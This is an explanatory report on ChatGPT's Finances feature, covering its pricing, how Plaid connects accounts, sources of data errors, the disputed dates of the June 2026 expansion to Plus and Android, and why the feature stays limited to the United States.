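# ChatGPT's personal finance feature: the June 2026 expansion from Pro to Plus subscribers

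## ChatGPT's plans and how a bank account is connected

In late June 2026, OpenAI let US subscribers on the $20-a-month Plus plan for its chatbot, ChatGPT, connect their bank, card and investment accounts to it. OpenAI calls the feature Finances. US subscribers on the more expensive Pro plan had been able to use it on the web and Apple devices since May 15, and the June expansion also brought it to Android, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

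### The plans and what they cost

Individuals can use ChatGPT for nothing on the Free plan or pay by the month for Go, Plus or Pro. Paying more mostly buys higher usage limits and access to stronger models. These were the US prices in mid-2026, with the date on which each plan gained Finances:

| Plan | US price per month | Finances available from |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | October 2026 |
| Go | $8 | October 2026 |
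| Plus | $20 | late June 2026 |
| Pro | $100 or $200 | May 15, 2026 |

Go is the newest of the four plans. OpenAI first sold it in India in August 2025 and set the US price at $8 when it took the plan worldwide, according to the company's *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide*. VentureBeat still listed Go at $8 in April 2026. OpenAI's help page *What is ChatGPT Plus?* lists Plus at $20.

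In early June 2026, ChatGPT Pro was available at two prices. OpenAI launched Pro on December 5, 2024 at $200 a month, ten times the price of Plus, as Fortune (2024) reported, and added a $100 version on April 9, 2026. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* described the two versions in early June as having the same core capabilities but different allowances. The $100 version had five times the usage limits of Plus, and the $200 version had twenty times.

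This is why press reports of the May launch disagree about what Finances cost. Hall's *OpenAI just released new personal finance features for ChatGPT customers* put Pro at $100 a month, and ARY News' *ChatGPT personal finance feature tracks your spending and bank accounts* put it at $200. OpenAI sold Pro at both prices and did not limit the preview to either version, so someone who wanted only Finances had to pay $100 a month in May and $20 from late June. OpenAI sells Pro and Plus only by the month, so a year of access came to $1,200 on the cheaper Pro plan and $240 on Plus.

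At some point after early June, OpenAI stopped selling the $200 version to new customers. It published no release note at the time, so it is unclear whether new customers could still buy that version in the week of the June expansion. On September 29, OpenAI announced that new subscribers could buy it again and introduced a third version at $500. By late November all three were on sale, according to the updated edition of OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*.

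### Connecting an account

To connect an account, a user opens Finances from ChatGPT's sidebar and selects "Get started", or types "@Finances, connect my accounts" in any conversation, according to OpenAI's May launch post, *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026). Both routes lead to Plaid, a company that transfers account data from banks, card issuers and brokers to other companies' apps with the customer's permission. Plaid connects to more than 12,000 financial institutions, including Chase, Fidelity, Schwab and American Express, so OpenAI does not need to build a separate link to each.

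The user picks an institution and signs in. Where the password goes depends on the institution, and Plaid describes three arrangements:

- Many institutions use OAuth, a standard method for granting an app access to data. The customer signs in on the bank's own website, and the bank then gives Plaid a token, a kind of digital key that opens the agreed data without revealing the password.
- Some banks have the customer type the login into Plaid's window. Plaid uses it to make the connection and does not store it.
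- With other institutions Plaid does store the username and password, and uses them to collect the data. One reason it gives is that a bank may still be in the middle of moving to OAuth.

Plaid does not pass the login to the app in any of these cases, so OpenAI never receives a customer's bank password. In the last case, though, a company other than the bank also holds the password.

Next the user chooses what to share. According to Plaid's guide for institutions, a customer with several accounts at an OAuth bank signs in, then returns to Plaid's window and selects the ones to link. The customer can connect a checking account and leave out a savings account. In TechRadar's *I tried ChatGPT's new finance feature*, written after the June expansion, the reviewer hesitated at first, then connected some accounts, reasoning that the tool could not carry out transactions. The reviewer found the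 setup as easy as that of any other ChatGPT plug-in.

ChatGPT then copies and sorts the data. This usually takes a few minutes and in rare cases several hours, according to OpenAI's help page for the feature, *Finances in ChatGPT*. Part of the wait comes from how Plaid delivers transactions. Plaid's guide for developers, *Introduction to Transactions*, explains that the most recent 30 days can arrive first, with older records following, and that the transfer takes longer when an app requests more history. An app gets 90 days by default and can request up to 730. OpenAI's help page gives no figure for what ChatGPT requests. A sample conversation in the launch post covers spending from February 1 to May 9, which is 98 days. This is only weak evidence that ChatGPT requests more than the default, because the example may be invented.

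After the first transfer, Plaid typically checks each institution for new transactions between one and four times a day, so a card purchase at lunchtime may be missing from ChatGPT's answers that evening. The Finances page shows the time of the last sync.

Sorting means giving each transaction a category, such as groceries or transport. This is difficult because banks' descriptions of payments are "fragmented, inconsistent, and often cryptic", according to Plaid's chief technology officer, Robinson (2026), in *What ChatGPT's new experience signals for digital finance*. Plaid gives a transaction a broad category, a narrower one and a level of confidence. An example in Plaid's *Personal Finance Category migration guide* labels a transaction as general merchandise, then electronics, with very high confidence. Plaid typically assigns a category to 95% of transactions, but some of those categories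 will be wrong. OpenAI says ChatGPT also categorizes the data, but doesn't explain how far it relies on Plaid's labels.

Once the data is in, the user sees a dashboard that breaks down spending by category, compares the current month with recent ones, and lists subscriptions, household bills and upcoming payments. People with investments can also see how their portfolio is divided among shares, bonds, funds, cash and cryptocurrency, and how their net worth has changed. OpenAI shows a panel only if the connected accounts supply enough data for it. It added a panel for Experian credit scores in September. Users can rearrange the panels and ask ChatGPT questions from the dashboard or an ordinary conversation.

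### What ChatGPT can see and what it cannot do

Through a connection ChatGPT can read four kinds of information:

- balances
- transactions
- investments
- debts, such as card balances and mortgages

ChatGPT has read-only access to connected accounts and cannot see full account numbers. OpenAI says ChatGPT cannot transfer money, pay bills, make trades, or change account settings or retirement contributions. It also cannot open or close accounts through Finances. For taxes, it can organize information and point out deductions to look into, but it does not file returns.

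If ChatGPT recommends moving idle cash into a savings account with a better rate, the user has to make the transfer through the bank. A bad recommendation can still cost the user money, but only if they act on it.

The read-only limit applies to Finances, not to all of ChatGPT. On August 25, 2026, OpenAI began letting Plus and Pro subscribers use ChatGPT Work, its agent for longer tasks, to act on some websites that require a login. The agent asks for confirmation before it completes a payment. It is a separate tool with its own permissions, and connecting a bank through Plaid does not turn it on.

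### Why data can be missing or wrong

A successful sign-in shows only that Plaid reached the institution. OpenAI warns that a bank may share an account's balance but leave out the full transaction history, the investment holdings, or a loan's interest rate and due dates. A plan to pay off the highest-interest debt first requires the rate on each debt, so the user has to supply any rate that a card issuer does not send. ChatGPT can store the answer as a financial memory, OpenAI's term for a fact about a user's money that ChatGPT keeps for later financial conversations. Users can also add facts that no bank would report, such as a loan from their parents.

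Transaction history can be short for the same reason. Capital One provides only 90 days of transactions, according to Plaid's *Troubleshooting Transactions*. A Capital One customer who connected on June 26 would have started with transactions going back only to late March, so ChatGPT would have had no bank data from the previous Christmas. The record grows after that because Plaid keeps each new transaction for as long as the connection lasts.

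A connection may also lapse because the bank is offline or requires the customer to enter a security code or accept new terms before it releases more data. During an outage, Finances may keep showing figures from the last successful sync, which the user can tell apart from current ones only by checking the date.

The spending total can be wrong even when every record has arrived correctly. Suppose someone buys $600 of groceries and fuel on a credit card, pays the $600 card bill from a checking account, and moves $500 from checking to savings. They have spent $600, but a program that added up all the outgoing payments would report $1,700. It would count the purchases again when the card bill was paid, and it would count the transfer to savings as spending. Budgeting apps have long had to deal with this. Copilot Money's *How to type and categorize credit card payment transactions* tells users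 to leave card payments marked as internal transfers, except when they are paying down an old balance and want that to appear in their monthly budget.

The right way to treat a card payment also depends on which accounts the user has connected. If the card in this example is not connected, the $600 payment from checking is the only record ChatGPT has of the groceries and fuel, and a program that ignored card payments would report no spending. To avoid this mistake using bank data alone, ChatGPT must work out that a card is missing. The mistake is more likely when users leave accounts out for privacy.

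Pending transactions can also cause double counting. A card purchase usually starts as pending and becomes final, or "posted", after one to five business days, though it can take up to fourteen. Plaid's *Transaction states* explains that the posted version arrives as a new transaction and that the app has to delete the pending one. If the app doesn't, it counts the purchase twice. The amounts may differ, as when a restaurant charge is pending without the tip and posts with it. Gas stations, hotels and car-rental firms also place temporary holds on a card, which can appear as pending charges and then disappear without any money moving. Some institutions, including Capital One and USAA, don't send pending transactions, which avoids the duplicates but means that recent purchases show up later.

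OpenAI says transfers, card payments, duplicate pending transactions and reimbursements can make a spending breakdown wrong. For example, someone who pays $80 for a group dinner and gets $60 back from friends has spent $20, but the card record shows $80. OpenAI suggests asking ChatGPT which transactions it included, reclassifying the wrong ones and having it remember the correction. This works for errors the user notices, such as a $1,700 total in a month when they spent $600, but a single duplicated restaurant bill is probably harder to spot.

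## The May 2026 preview for US Pro subscribers

OpenAI released Finances to US Pro subscribers on May 15, 2026, but not in ChatGPT's Android app. Subscribers with Android phones could use the preview only on the web until late June. OpenAI gave no reason for the omission in its launch post.

### What Pro subscribers got

Finances probably works with fewer institutions than the 12,000 or more on Plaid's network, because OpenAI warns on its help page that some of them don't support the data Finances needs. Not all of the institutions are banks. Engadget's *ChatGPT will offer personalized financial advice (if you connect your bank account)* mentions Affirm, which lends to shoppers, and the brokerage Robinhood alongside Citi and Chase.

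Conversations about connected accounts ran by default on GPT-5.5 Thinking, then OpenAI's latest model for multi-step reasoning. Pro subscribers could also use GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored slightly higher on OpenAI's own test of financial questions. OpenAI kept that model for the Pro plan, so Plus subscribers would not get it when the feature expanded to them in June.

The questions OpenAI suggested, reprinted in MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Connect to Your Financial Accounts for Budgeting Advice*, varied widely in difficulty. One was how much a recent vacation cost, for which ChatGPT has to find the right transactions and add them up. Another was whether the user could afford a lower-paying job that left more time at home with the children. Bank records contain only some of the information needed to answer that, and the user would have to supply the rest, such as the new salary.

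To show what connecting an account adds, OpenAI published two answers to a request for a plan to save a little more over the next few months. Without account data, ChatGPT gave general tips, such as cutting takeout from five times a week to two. With account data, it listed what the user had spent in five categories since February 1. It then proposed monthly limits for dining, shopping and transportation and a weekly limit for groceries, and said the plan could save the user, who earned $110,000 a year, about $705 a month.

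The second answer is more specific, but its savings estimates don't follow from its spending figures. The user had spent about $1,620 on dining and drinks in 98 days, or roughly $500 a month. A limit of $450 would save about $50 a month, but the plan lists $200. The plan also overstates the savings on shopping (about $90, listed as $200) and transportation (about $50, listed as $150). Even with the plan's full estimates for groceries and subscriptions, the total is about $345 a month, roughly half the amount ChatGPT gave. The limits would save more if the user's spending had risen sharply by May, but the example doesn't include monthly figures. The plan also recommends an automatic transfer of $500 a month to savings. A user who kept to every limit would still need about $155 a month from elsewhere to cover it.

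### Why OpenAI started small

OpenAI said it was starting with a smaller group to "learn from real-world use, improve the experience, and expand thoughtfully". It planned to add Plus subscribers next, with the goal of making Finances available to everyone. The company gave no dates or criteria for expanding.

It also did not define "everyone". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI previews personal finance features in ChatGPT Pro* (2026) took the word as a hint that free accounts might eventually be included, while Thurrott, a technology news site, reported that free users would follow. OpenAI kept to this order within the United States, giving Plus subscribers access about six weeks after the preview began and Free and Go users access after twenty weeks.

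A small preview limits how many people a mistake can affect, which makes it a sensible way to start a product that handles bank data. But Pro subscribers, who pay at least $100 a month for a chatbot, probably earn more than most ChatGPT users and are more likely to own investments. Testing with them would tend to expose problems with brokerage accounts sooner than problems with overdrafts or payday loans, which matter more to people with little money.

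There is little public evidence of how the preview went. In its launch post, OpenAI promoted the product with a quote from one early tester, the psychologist Richard K. Sohn, who said Finances had helped produce a realistic monthly plan for paying off a mortgage. In its June release note, OpenAI announced the expansion but did not say how many Pro subscribers had connected an account or what it had learned from them.

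### The 200 million figure

OpenAI said more than 200 million people a month were already asking ChatGPT about budgeting, investments, financial goals and similar topics. This is good evidence that people want to ask a chatbot about money, but weak evidence of how many would connect a bank account. Connecting a checking account shares months of purchases at once, while someone asking whether to pay off a loan or invest can leave out the bank's name and anything embarrassing.

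The figure also covers far more people than could use the preview, since only US Pro subscribers could connect an account on May 15. In the launch post, OpenAI didn't break the figure down by country or plan, or explain what counts as a money question. If one request for help splitting a restaurant bill counts, the 200 million includes many people with no interest in a financial planner.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Taps Plaid to Connect Bank Accounts* quoted Plaid's chief technology officer, Will Robinson, as saying that more than half of Americans think managing money without AI will soon feel outdated. People can expect that change without wanting to share their own bank records. A better measure of demand would be the share of eligible subscribers who connected an account and still had it connected a few months later.

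### Hiro and the origins of Finances

In April 2026, about a month before the launch, OpenAI bought Hiro Finance, a startup that made an AI financial planning app. Hiro's founder, Ethan Bloch, and the rest of its roughly ten employees joined OpenAI, according to TNW's *OpenAI acquires Hiro, an AI personal finance startup*. The companies didn't disclose the price. Bloch had founded Digit, which automated saving for consumers, and sold it to Oportun in 2021 for more than $200 million.

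Hiro was founded in 2023 but had released its AI tool only about five months before the sale. Users entered their salary, debts and monthly costs, and the app modeled the results of different choices. They could also check its arithmetic, which TNW considered notable because language models were known to be weak with numbers. The savings plan in OpenAI's launch post shows that a similar check would have been useful in Finances too.

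Hiro planned to close its app on April 20 and delete all user data by May 13, two days before OpenAI released Finances. Hiro customers who wanted to continue in ChatGPT would have had to start over and, at first, pay for Pro.

Hiro's staff probably contributed to a product that OpenAI was already building. An OpenAI spokesperson told Engadget that work on the feature had begun before the purchase. Quartz reported that OpenAI said Hiro's financial expertise had contributed but did not give the team sole credit. The timing supports this account, since ten people who arrived in April could hardly have built the Plaid connection and the dashboard by mid-May while also working with more than 50 finance professionals to test the answers.

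### What happened to the Intuit features

OpenAI also planned to bring in Intuit, the company behind the tax software TurboTax and Credit Karma, a service that helps people improve their credit and find cards and loans. In the launch post, OpenAI said Intuit support was "coming soon" and gave two examples of what it could allow:

- A user who received a credit card recommendation could see their odds of approval and submit an application.
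- A user who asked about the tax on a stock sale could get an estimate and book a session with a local tax expert.

OpenAI called these examples part of its "vision" for ChatGPT, which is weaker than a promise to release them. Some press coverage was less cautious. PYMNTS reported that users would be able to do all of this once Intuit support was live, and SiliconANGLE reported that future versions of ChatGPT would submit card applications.

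The two companies were already partners. In November 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a multi-year partnership that included an agreement worth more than $100 million for Intuit to use OpenAI's models in its products. In return, Intuit would offer its apps inside ChatGPT. According to Intuit (2026), those apps became available to US users on Free, Plus and Pro on February 5, 2026, more than three months before Finances. The TurboTax app can estimate a refund and schedule a session with a tax expert. The Credit Karma app helps users shop for credit cards and loans they are more likely to be approved for.

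Much of what OpenAI described in May was therefore already available in ChatGPT, even to free users. But Intuit's apps were not linked to the accounts a user had connected to Finances. The apps rely on data that customers connect to Intuit, which Intuit says stays within its apps. Someone who had linked a brokerage to Finances would presumably still have to give TurboTax the details of a stock sale separately.

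None of the planned features had reached Finances by the June expansion. OpenAI's June 26 release note covers the Plus plan and Android but doesn't mention Intuit.

The Intuit features had almost certainly still not arrived by early December, more than six months after OpenAI described Intuit support as coming soon. OpenAI's help page, updated after Finances opened to Free and Go users, lists only two connections, Plaid for financial accounts and Experian for credit reports. Releasebot's *ChatGPT Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's release notes from October 29 to December 2, and they include no Intuit feature for Finances. OpenAI doesn't announce every change, but it would be strange to introduce card applications and leave them off the help page.

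OpenAI added Experian credit scores in September, which cover a small part of the original plan. A score helps a user judge whether a lender will accept them, but the help page doesn't list approval odds for particular cards among the things ChatGPT can show.

On November 13, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet for US Pro subscribers. It lets a user's "dot", OpenAI's name for an agent that keeps working between conversations, pay for a purchase after the user approves it with a face or fingerprint scan. Wallet, too, is separate from Finances.

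Intuit still sees chatbots as a way to find customers. On a November 19 earnings call, its chief executive, Sasan Goodarzi, called AI tools and agents "new front doors for discovery", according to PYMNTS's *Intuit CEO Says AI Tools Are New Front Doors for Discovery* (2026). Intuit's separate apps already serve that purpose. When they launched in February, Intuit stressed that it would keep control of its customer relationships and data. A closer link with Finances might weaken that control, which could help explain the delay, but this is only a guess.

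### How people received the launch

The only outside executives quoted in launch reports by Engadget, Quartz, PYMNTS, SiliconANGLE and MacRumors work for Plaid, which had an interest in the launch going well. The reports quote no bank, budgeting-app company or independent financial adviser. Plaid's chief executive, Zach Perret, presented the preview as an early version. "What we launch with is not what we'll end with," he told Bloomberg, according to Quartz.

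Perplexity, which makes a competing chatbot, had already announced its own Plaid connection earlier in 2026, as Thurrott noted. Budgeting apps can also get bank data through Plaid, which serves more than 9,000 apps and services, so access to the data gave OpenAI little advantage over them. Its main advantage was probably that so many people already used ChatGPT, though most of them couldn't use Finances during the preview.

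On MacRumors, a news site about Apple, all six comments in the top-rated list rejected the feature or made fun of it. The highest-rated, with a score of 178, was "Hahaha. Nope. Just nope." People who comment on an Apple news site are not a representative sample of ChatGPT users, and readers can upvote a joke without much thought. Still, the comments suggest that some people who use a chatbot may not want it to see their bank account.

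Two of the jokes were about losing money. In one, a user begs HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, to give their money back. In the other, ChatGPT has donated all of the user's money to charity. Finances had read-only access, so it could not take or donate a user's money.

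## The June 2026 expansion to Plus subscribers and Android

In late June, US Plus subscribers gained access to Finances on the web, iOS, and Android. US Pro subscribers, who already had the feature, gained access on Android. Free and Go users did not get it until October.

OpenAI (2026) announced no new functions for Finances in its June release note.

For Pro subscribers with Android phones, the change mostly added convenience, since Finances already worked in a browser. OpenAI did not add Finances to ChatGPT's Mac desktop app until November 12, according to 新浪网's *Mac版ChatGPT新增“财务”入口* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal Sina.

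### When access began

Four dates are in circulation for the expansion or its announcement:

- On Thursday, June 25, OpenAI added a line to the top of its May launch post. It said Finances was "now available" to US Plus and Pro subscribers on the web, iOS and Android.
- On Friday, June 26, OpenAI published the release note. It said Finances "is rolling out" to Plus subscribers on the web and iOS, and was "now available" on Android to both plans.
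- On Tuesday, June 30, ChatGPT's account on X announced the expansion, and the Apple news site 9to5Mac reported it that afternoon.
- On Wednesday, July 1, the Taiwanese news site NOWnews reported that access had begun on June 30.

The expansion began before June 30. Tech Dev Notes, a site that records changes to apps, logged the contents of the release note at noon California time on June 26 in its *2026-06-26 Release Notes Summary* (2026), so OpenAI can't have written the note after the X announcement and backdated it. The only evidence for the June 25 date is OpenAI's own label.

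OpenAI's two notices are slightly inconsistent. If every Plus subscriber had Finances on Thursday, OpenAI had no reason to write on Friday that it was still rolling out. OpenAI most likely switched the feature on for some Plus accounts on June 25 or 26, added the rest over the next few days, and delayed the X announcement until most people who read it would find Finances in their sidebar. This is an inference, since OpenAI did not explain the dates. But it had also released the preview gradually, warning in its May release note that some eligible users might not see the feature right away.

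Alternatively, every Plus subscriber may have had access by Friday, and OpenAI may have preferred to announce it after the weekend. However, OpenAI launched the preview on a Friday, so it doesn't always avoid them. The company never said when all Plus subscribers had access.

The press reports are easier to reconcile. Hall (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's personal finance features for ChatGPT expands to more customers*, published by 9to5Mac on June 30, that the feature "is now available" to Plus customers, which was true whether it had arrived that day or five days earlier. About eleven hours later, 顏 (2026) wrote in *ChatGPT擴展理財功能了！可連結金融帳戶 月費及限制地區一次看*, published by NOWnews, that OpenAI had opened the feature to Plus subscribers from June 30. The reporter probably mistook the announcement date for the date access began.

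June 26, exactly six weeks after the preview began, is the best-supported date because an outside log confirms that OpenAI had announced the rollout by then. The uncertainty about the date cost subscribers little. Someone who bought Plus on June 26 because of the release note but did not see Finances until June 30 would have lost four days of a $20 month, or less than $3.

The expansion seems to have attracted less press attention than the May launch. Hall added two sentences to the top of the May article and left the original text below, so most of the page still described a preview for Pro subscribers. The update mentioned the lower price but not Android. TechRadar published its hands-on review, *I let ChatGPT look at my bank account and survived* (Schwartz, 2026), on July 1.

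### What access cost

The lowest price of a plan with Finances fell by 80%, from $100 to $20 a month, a difference of $960 over a year.

OpenAI did not cut the price of Pro or Plus. It put the feature on the cheaper plan and made no separate charge for it, so what the change was worth depended on what a person was already paying:

| Plan the person already had | Extra monthly cost of getting Finances in May | Extra monthly cost from late June |
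|---|---|---|
| Free | $100 | $20 |
| Go | $92 | $12 |
| Plus | $80 | $0 |
| Pro | $0 | $0 |

Existing Plus subscribers gained the most because in late June they became able to connect a bank account at no extra cost. In May, that had required a subscription five times the price of theirs.

People who had bought Pro only for Finances could now move down to Plus and save at least $80 a month, though they would lose access to GPT-5.5 Pro and have lower usage limits. Someone who subscribed to the $100 version of Pro on May 15 would have paid again on June 15, spending $200 before Plus subscribers got the feature. Two months of Plus would have cost $40, so that subscriber would have paid an extra $160 for about six weeks of early access.

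The lower price also makes it more plausible that Finances could pay for itself. In the sample savings plan in its launch post, OpenAI estimated that canceling unneeded subscriptions would save the user $30 a month. A $100 Pro subscription costs more than three times that amount, while a $20 Plus subscription costs two thirds of it. Based on the sample user's spending figures, the user could save about $345 a month in total, of which Pro would take 29% and Plus 6%. These comparisons assume that the user buys the plan only for Finances and keeps to the budget.

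### What changed and what stayed the same

| | May 15, 2026 | End of June 2026 | Changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans | Pro | Plus and Pro | Yes |
| Lowest price per month | $100 | $20 | Yes |
| Country | United States | United States | No |
| Devices | Web and iOS | Web, iOS and Android | Yes |
| Institutions | More than 12,000 | No new figure | None announced |
| Default model | GPT-5.5 Thinking | No new default named | None announced |
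| Permissions | Read-only | Read-only | No |
| Usage limits for Finances | Not stated | Not stated | Unknown |

OpenAI did not mention institutions or models in its June notices. The number of institutions probably stayed about the same, since OpenAI still put it at more than 12,000 on its help page in the autumn.

The default model probably stayed the same too, but its name had disappeared from ChatGPT's model menu. OpenAI simplified the menu on June 10, renaming "Thinking Standard" to "Medium" and "Thinking Extended" to "High". Plus subscribers could choose either of these or the faster "Instant". Only Pro subscribers could choose "Extra High", which reasons for longer, or the two settings for GPT-5.5 Pro. OpenAI did not say which level of reasoning Finances used by default, so it is unclear whether the same question got the same amount of reasoning on both plans.

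Access also remained read-only. In May, a Bloomberg article carried by BenefitsPRO (2026), drawing on an interview with OpenAI product lead Ty Geri, had described access as read-only "at the moment". OpenAI announced no change in June, and the restriction was still in place in the autumn.

According to the same article, home equity still doesn't show up in linked accounts after the expansion. If someone with a $300,000 house connects their $200,000 mortgage, a net worth total based only on connected accounts would include the debt but not the house, making it $300,000 too low. The user can add the house as a financial memory, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the dashboard then counts it toward net worth.

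The most important thing OpenAI left out is the usage limits. Plus has lower general limits than Pro. When OpenAI introduced the $100 version of Pro in April, it promised those subscribers unlimited access to GPT-5.4, then its main model. Questions about connected accounts probably count toward a subscriber's ordinary allowance, because they run on the same models as other conversations. If so, a Plus subscriber who reviews a budget once a month is unlikely to notice a limit, but one who spends an evening correcting the categories of a hundred transactions might.

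OpenAI also didn't explain what happens to a financial conversation when the allowance runs out. In ordinary conversations, subscribers who reach the limit for GPT-5.5 Instant get a smaller model. A similar switch in Finances would make mistakes with someone's budget more likely, because the smaller model is weaker.

Plus subscribers who connected an account in late June were also using a slightly different ChatGPT from the one Pro subscribers had used in mid-May. OpenAI had made three changes for both plans that could affect Finances:

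- From June 8, ChatGPT could put interactive bar, line and pie charts in its answers, which suits questions about where money went.
- From June 17, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of scheduled tasks, which let ChatGPT repeat a job or check connected apps for changes. A weekly check for new subscriptions would be an obvious use.
- From June 18, users could decide when ChatGPT had to ask before using a connected app.

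OpenAI did not say whether scheduled tasks could read bank data or whether the new permission setting covered Finances. The setting may well cover it, because users manage the Plaid connection in the Apps section of ChatGPT's settings.

### Whether Finances was still a preview

OpenAI stopped calling Finances a preview but never announced that the preview had ended. On June 25, it added a line to the launch post that describes Finances as "now available" and doesn't mention a preview. It left the original text unchanged below that line, where "preview" still appears twice, once for the product and once for the decision to start with a smaller group.

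The June release note doesn't label Finances a preview, but neither did the May note, so the omission is not evidence of a change in status. OpenAI's autumn help page has no preview label either.

OpenAI did not describe Finances as "generally available", the phrase it often uses to mark the end of a trial period. It used the phrase on June 25 for Codex Remote, a tool for controlling coding work on a computer from a phone, and on July 6 for its PowerPoint add-in. The omission may have been deliberate, since Free and Go users still had no access, or separate teams may write their announcements differently.

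The preview label probably made little practical difference. In its launch post, OpenAI set no special terms for the preview, such as a time limit or different rules for deleting data. The warning that ChatGPT does not replace professional financial advice applied before and after the expansion.

### How many people the expansion reached

OpenAI has not published the number of Plus or Pro subscribers in the United States. Its last official figure before the expansion, more than 50 million subscribers, covers all consumer plans worldwide. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* gave that figure in February 2026, and the company repeated it on March 31. OpenAI had not published a newer one by November, according to Airefs, a marketing company that tracks ChatGPT statistics.

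The best evidence on how those subscribers divide among the plans comes from leaked forecasts. The Information reported in April that, at the start of 2026, OpenAI expected Plus to lose 80% of its subscribers during the year, leaving about 9 million. OpenAI expected Go to grow to 112 million, partly because tens of millions of people would downgrade to it. Zitron's *OpenAI projects ChatGPT Plus subscriptions to drop* cites the same report as putting 2025 subscribers at 44 million for Plus and 3 million for Go.

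OpenAI also expected Pro subscribers to double in 2026 but remain below 1% of a total of 122 million. This implies fewer than 1.2 million Pro subscribers at the end of the forecast and roughly 600,000 at most in 2025. Plus subscribers would therefore have outnumbered Pro subscribers by more than 70 to 1 in 2025, and by at least 7 to 1 after the expected fall in Plus subscribers.

The expansion therefore probably made Finances available to many times more people than the preview had. The ratio in June could be lower than these figures suggest, because OpenAI made the forecast before it introduced the $100 version of Pro in April, which may have attracted more subscribers than the company expected. The forecast also covers subscribers worldwide, and Americans may be more likely than others to pay for Pro.

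Other estimates are older or less reliable. ARY News' *OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030, The Information Reports* says about 35 million people paid for Plus or Pro in July 2025, which fits with growth to 44 million later in the year. Appfigures' *ChatGPT Crosses $3 Billion in Mobile Revenue, Cementing AI's Paid Future* gives a much lower estimate of 10 to 12 million paying mobile subscribers, based on estimated app revenue of $338 million in December 2025. Appfigures warned that this method was not accurate. The estimate also excludes people who subscribed on the web, so it doesn't contradict the larger figures.

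None of these sources gives the share of Plus subscribers who live in the United States. If only one in ten did, the expansion would have reached about 900,000 people based on OpenAI's forecast for the end of 2026, or 4.4 million based on the 2025 figure. The real share may well be higher, so "millions" is a reasonable guess, but these sources don't support a more precise one.

OpenAI may have expanded Finances to Plus partly to discourage subscribers from switching to Go, but this was probably not the main reason. It expected many Plus subscribers to switch, and those who did so between late June and October would have lost the feature. However, OpenAI had already named Plus in May as the next plan to get Finances, and it gave Go users the feature only about fourteen weeks after Plus subscribers. It also hoped to earn more from showing ads to a larger number of users than from Plus subscriptions,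 so it had less reason to discourage switching.

No public figure shows how many people connected an account during the preview or after the expansion. The number of eligible subscribers is a poor substitute. Finances would have gained 18,000 users if 2% of 900,000 eligible people connected an account, but 880,000 if 20% of 4.4 million did.

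## Users outside the United States

In late June, OpenAI extended the feature to Plus subscribers and another type of phone, but kept it limited to the United States. Plus subscribers in cities such as London, Toronto and Dubai still could not connect a bank account to ChatGPT. OpenAI has kept this limit ever since. In October it made Finances free for people in the US, but even Pro subscribers in London still had no access.

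### Availability from May to December 2026

OpenAI also limited every later release to the United States, including the credit scores it added on September 21 and the expansion to Free and Go users on October 2. In mid-November, its help page still described Finances as available "in the U.S." on all four plans.

There is no sign that this changed by early December. *Chatgpt Dots* (Cole, 2026) reported that on December 2 OpenAI expanded dots, its always-on agents, to the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The report mentions no change to Finances.

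Eligibility depends on the user's location rather than the bank's. A British person living in New York seems to qualify, though their bank at home may not be on the list of institutions. An American in Berlin seems not to qualify, even with a Chase account. OpenAI doesn't explain on its help page how ChatGPT checks a user's location, or what happens to an existing bank connection when the user moves abroad.

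OpenAI has not explained why it limited the feature to users in the United States. It wanted to learn from a small preview first, but that does not explain the choice of country. Its launch post named no other countries. In the United Arab Emirates, tbreak's *ChatGPT can now analyze your bank account and give money advice* reported that OpenAI had not announced availability there.

The cost of computing is a poor explanation for why OpenAI offered Finances to Americans first. A question about a budget should cost about as much to answer from Toronto as from Chicago, and OpenAI gave Finances to Americans who pay nothing before it gave it to any paying subscriber abroad. Computing did matter for dots, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, had started with Pro subscribers partly because they use a lot of computing power.

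### How other ChatGPT launches compare

OpenAI often releases features in some countries before others, but the pattern varies:

| Feature | Launch in 2026 | Where it began | Arrival in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads | February 9 | US | UK on June 6; 31 European countries announced for late August |
| Finances | May 15 | US | None found by early December |
| Health | July 23 | US | None announced by October 30 |
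| Computer History | August 13 | Outside the EEA, Switzerland and the UK | August 20, for Pro |
| Dots (Pro plan) | September 29 | Supported markets outside the EEA, Switzerland and the UK | December 2 |
| Wallet | November 13 | US | None as of December 2 |

The dates for ads come from PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026).

OpenAI released dots and Computer History widely but held them back from Europe. It routinely groups the EEA, Switzerland and the UK together, and people who live there have a separate contract, the *Europe Terms of Use*. If European law were the only obstacle to Finances, OpenAI could have launched it in Canada, Australia and elsewhere while leaving Europe out. It didn't, so either there is another obstacle or OpenAI has chosen to wait.

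Computer History is also a reason to doubt that privacy law alone explains a delay of more than six months. It records what a user does in apps and on websites so that ChatGPT can refer to it later. Those records could reveal as much about a person as a bank statement, yet OpenAI opened the feature to European Pro subscribers after one week. But Computer History is off by default and runs only on Macs, so it may have been easier to clear for release than a feature that copies bank records to OpenAI's systems.

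Health is the ChatGPT feature most similar to Finances. It lets users connect medical records and Apple Health data, see a dashboard, and ask questions about the results. OpenAI released it to adults on all four individual plans at once, but only in the United States. Both features depend on records held by thousands of outside institutions, and the systems for getting those records differ by country.

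OpenAI's partners also limit where some simpler features work. When ChatGPT began finding restaurant tables in August, it could find them globally through OpenTable, in the US and Canada through Yelp, and only in the US through Resy.

### Where Plaid works and what it can collect

Plaid has built its network in North America and Europe, which could explain why Finances is unavailable in much of the world, including the UAE. The feature's absence from the UK and Canada is harder to explain this way, because Plaid has connected British bank accounts since 2019 and also serves Canada and many EU countries.

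The kinds of records Plaid can get may matter more. As of 2025, Plaid offered transaction data in Europe, but it offered its products for investments and loan details only in North America. A British version built on Plaid alone could therefore show spending and bills fairly well but get a user's overall financial position badly wrong.

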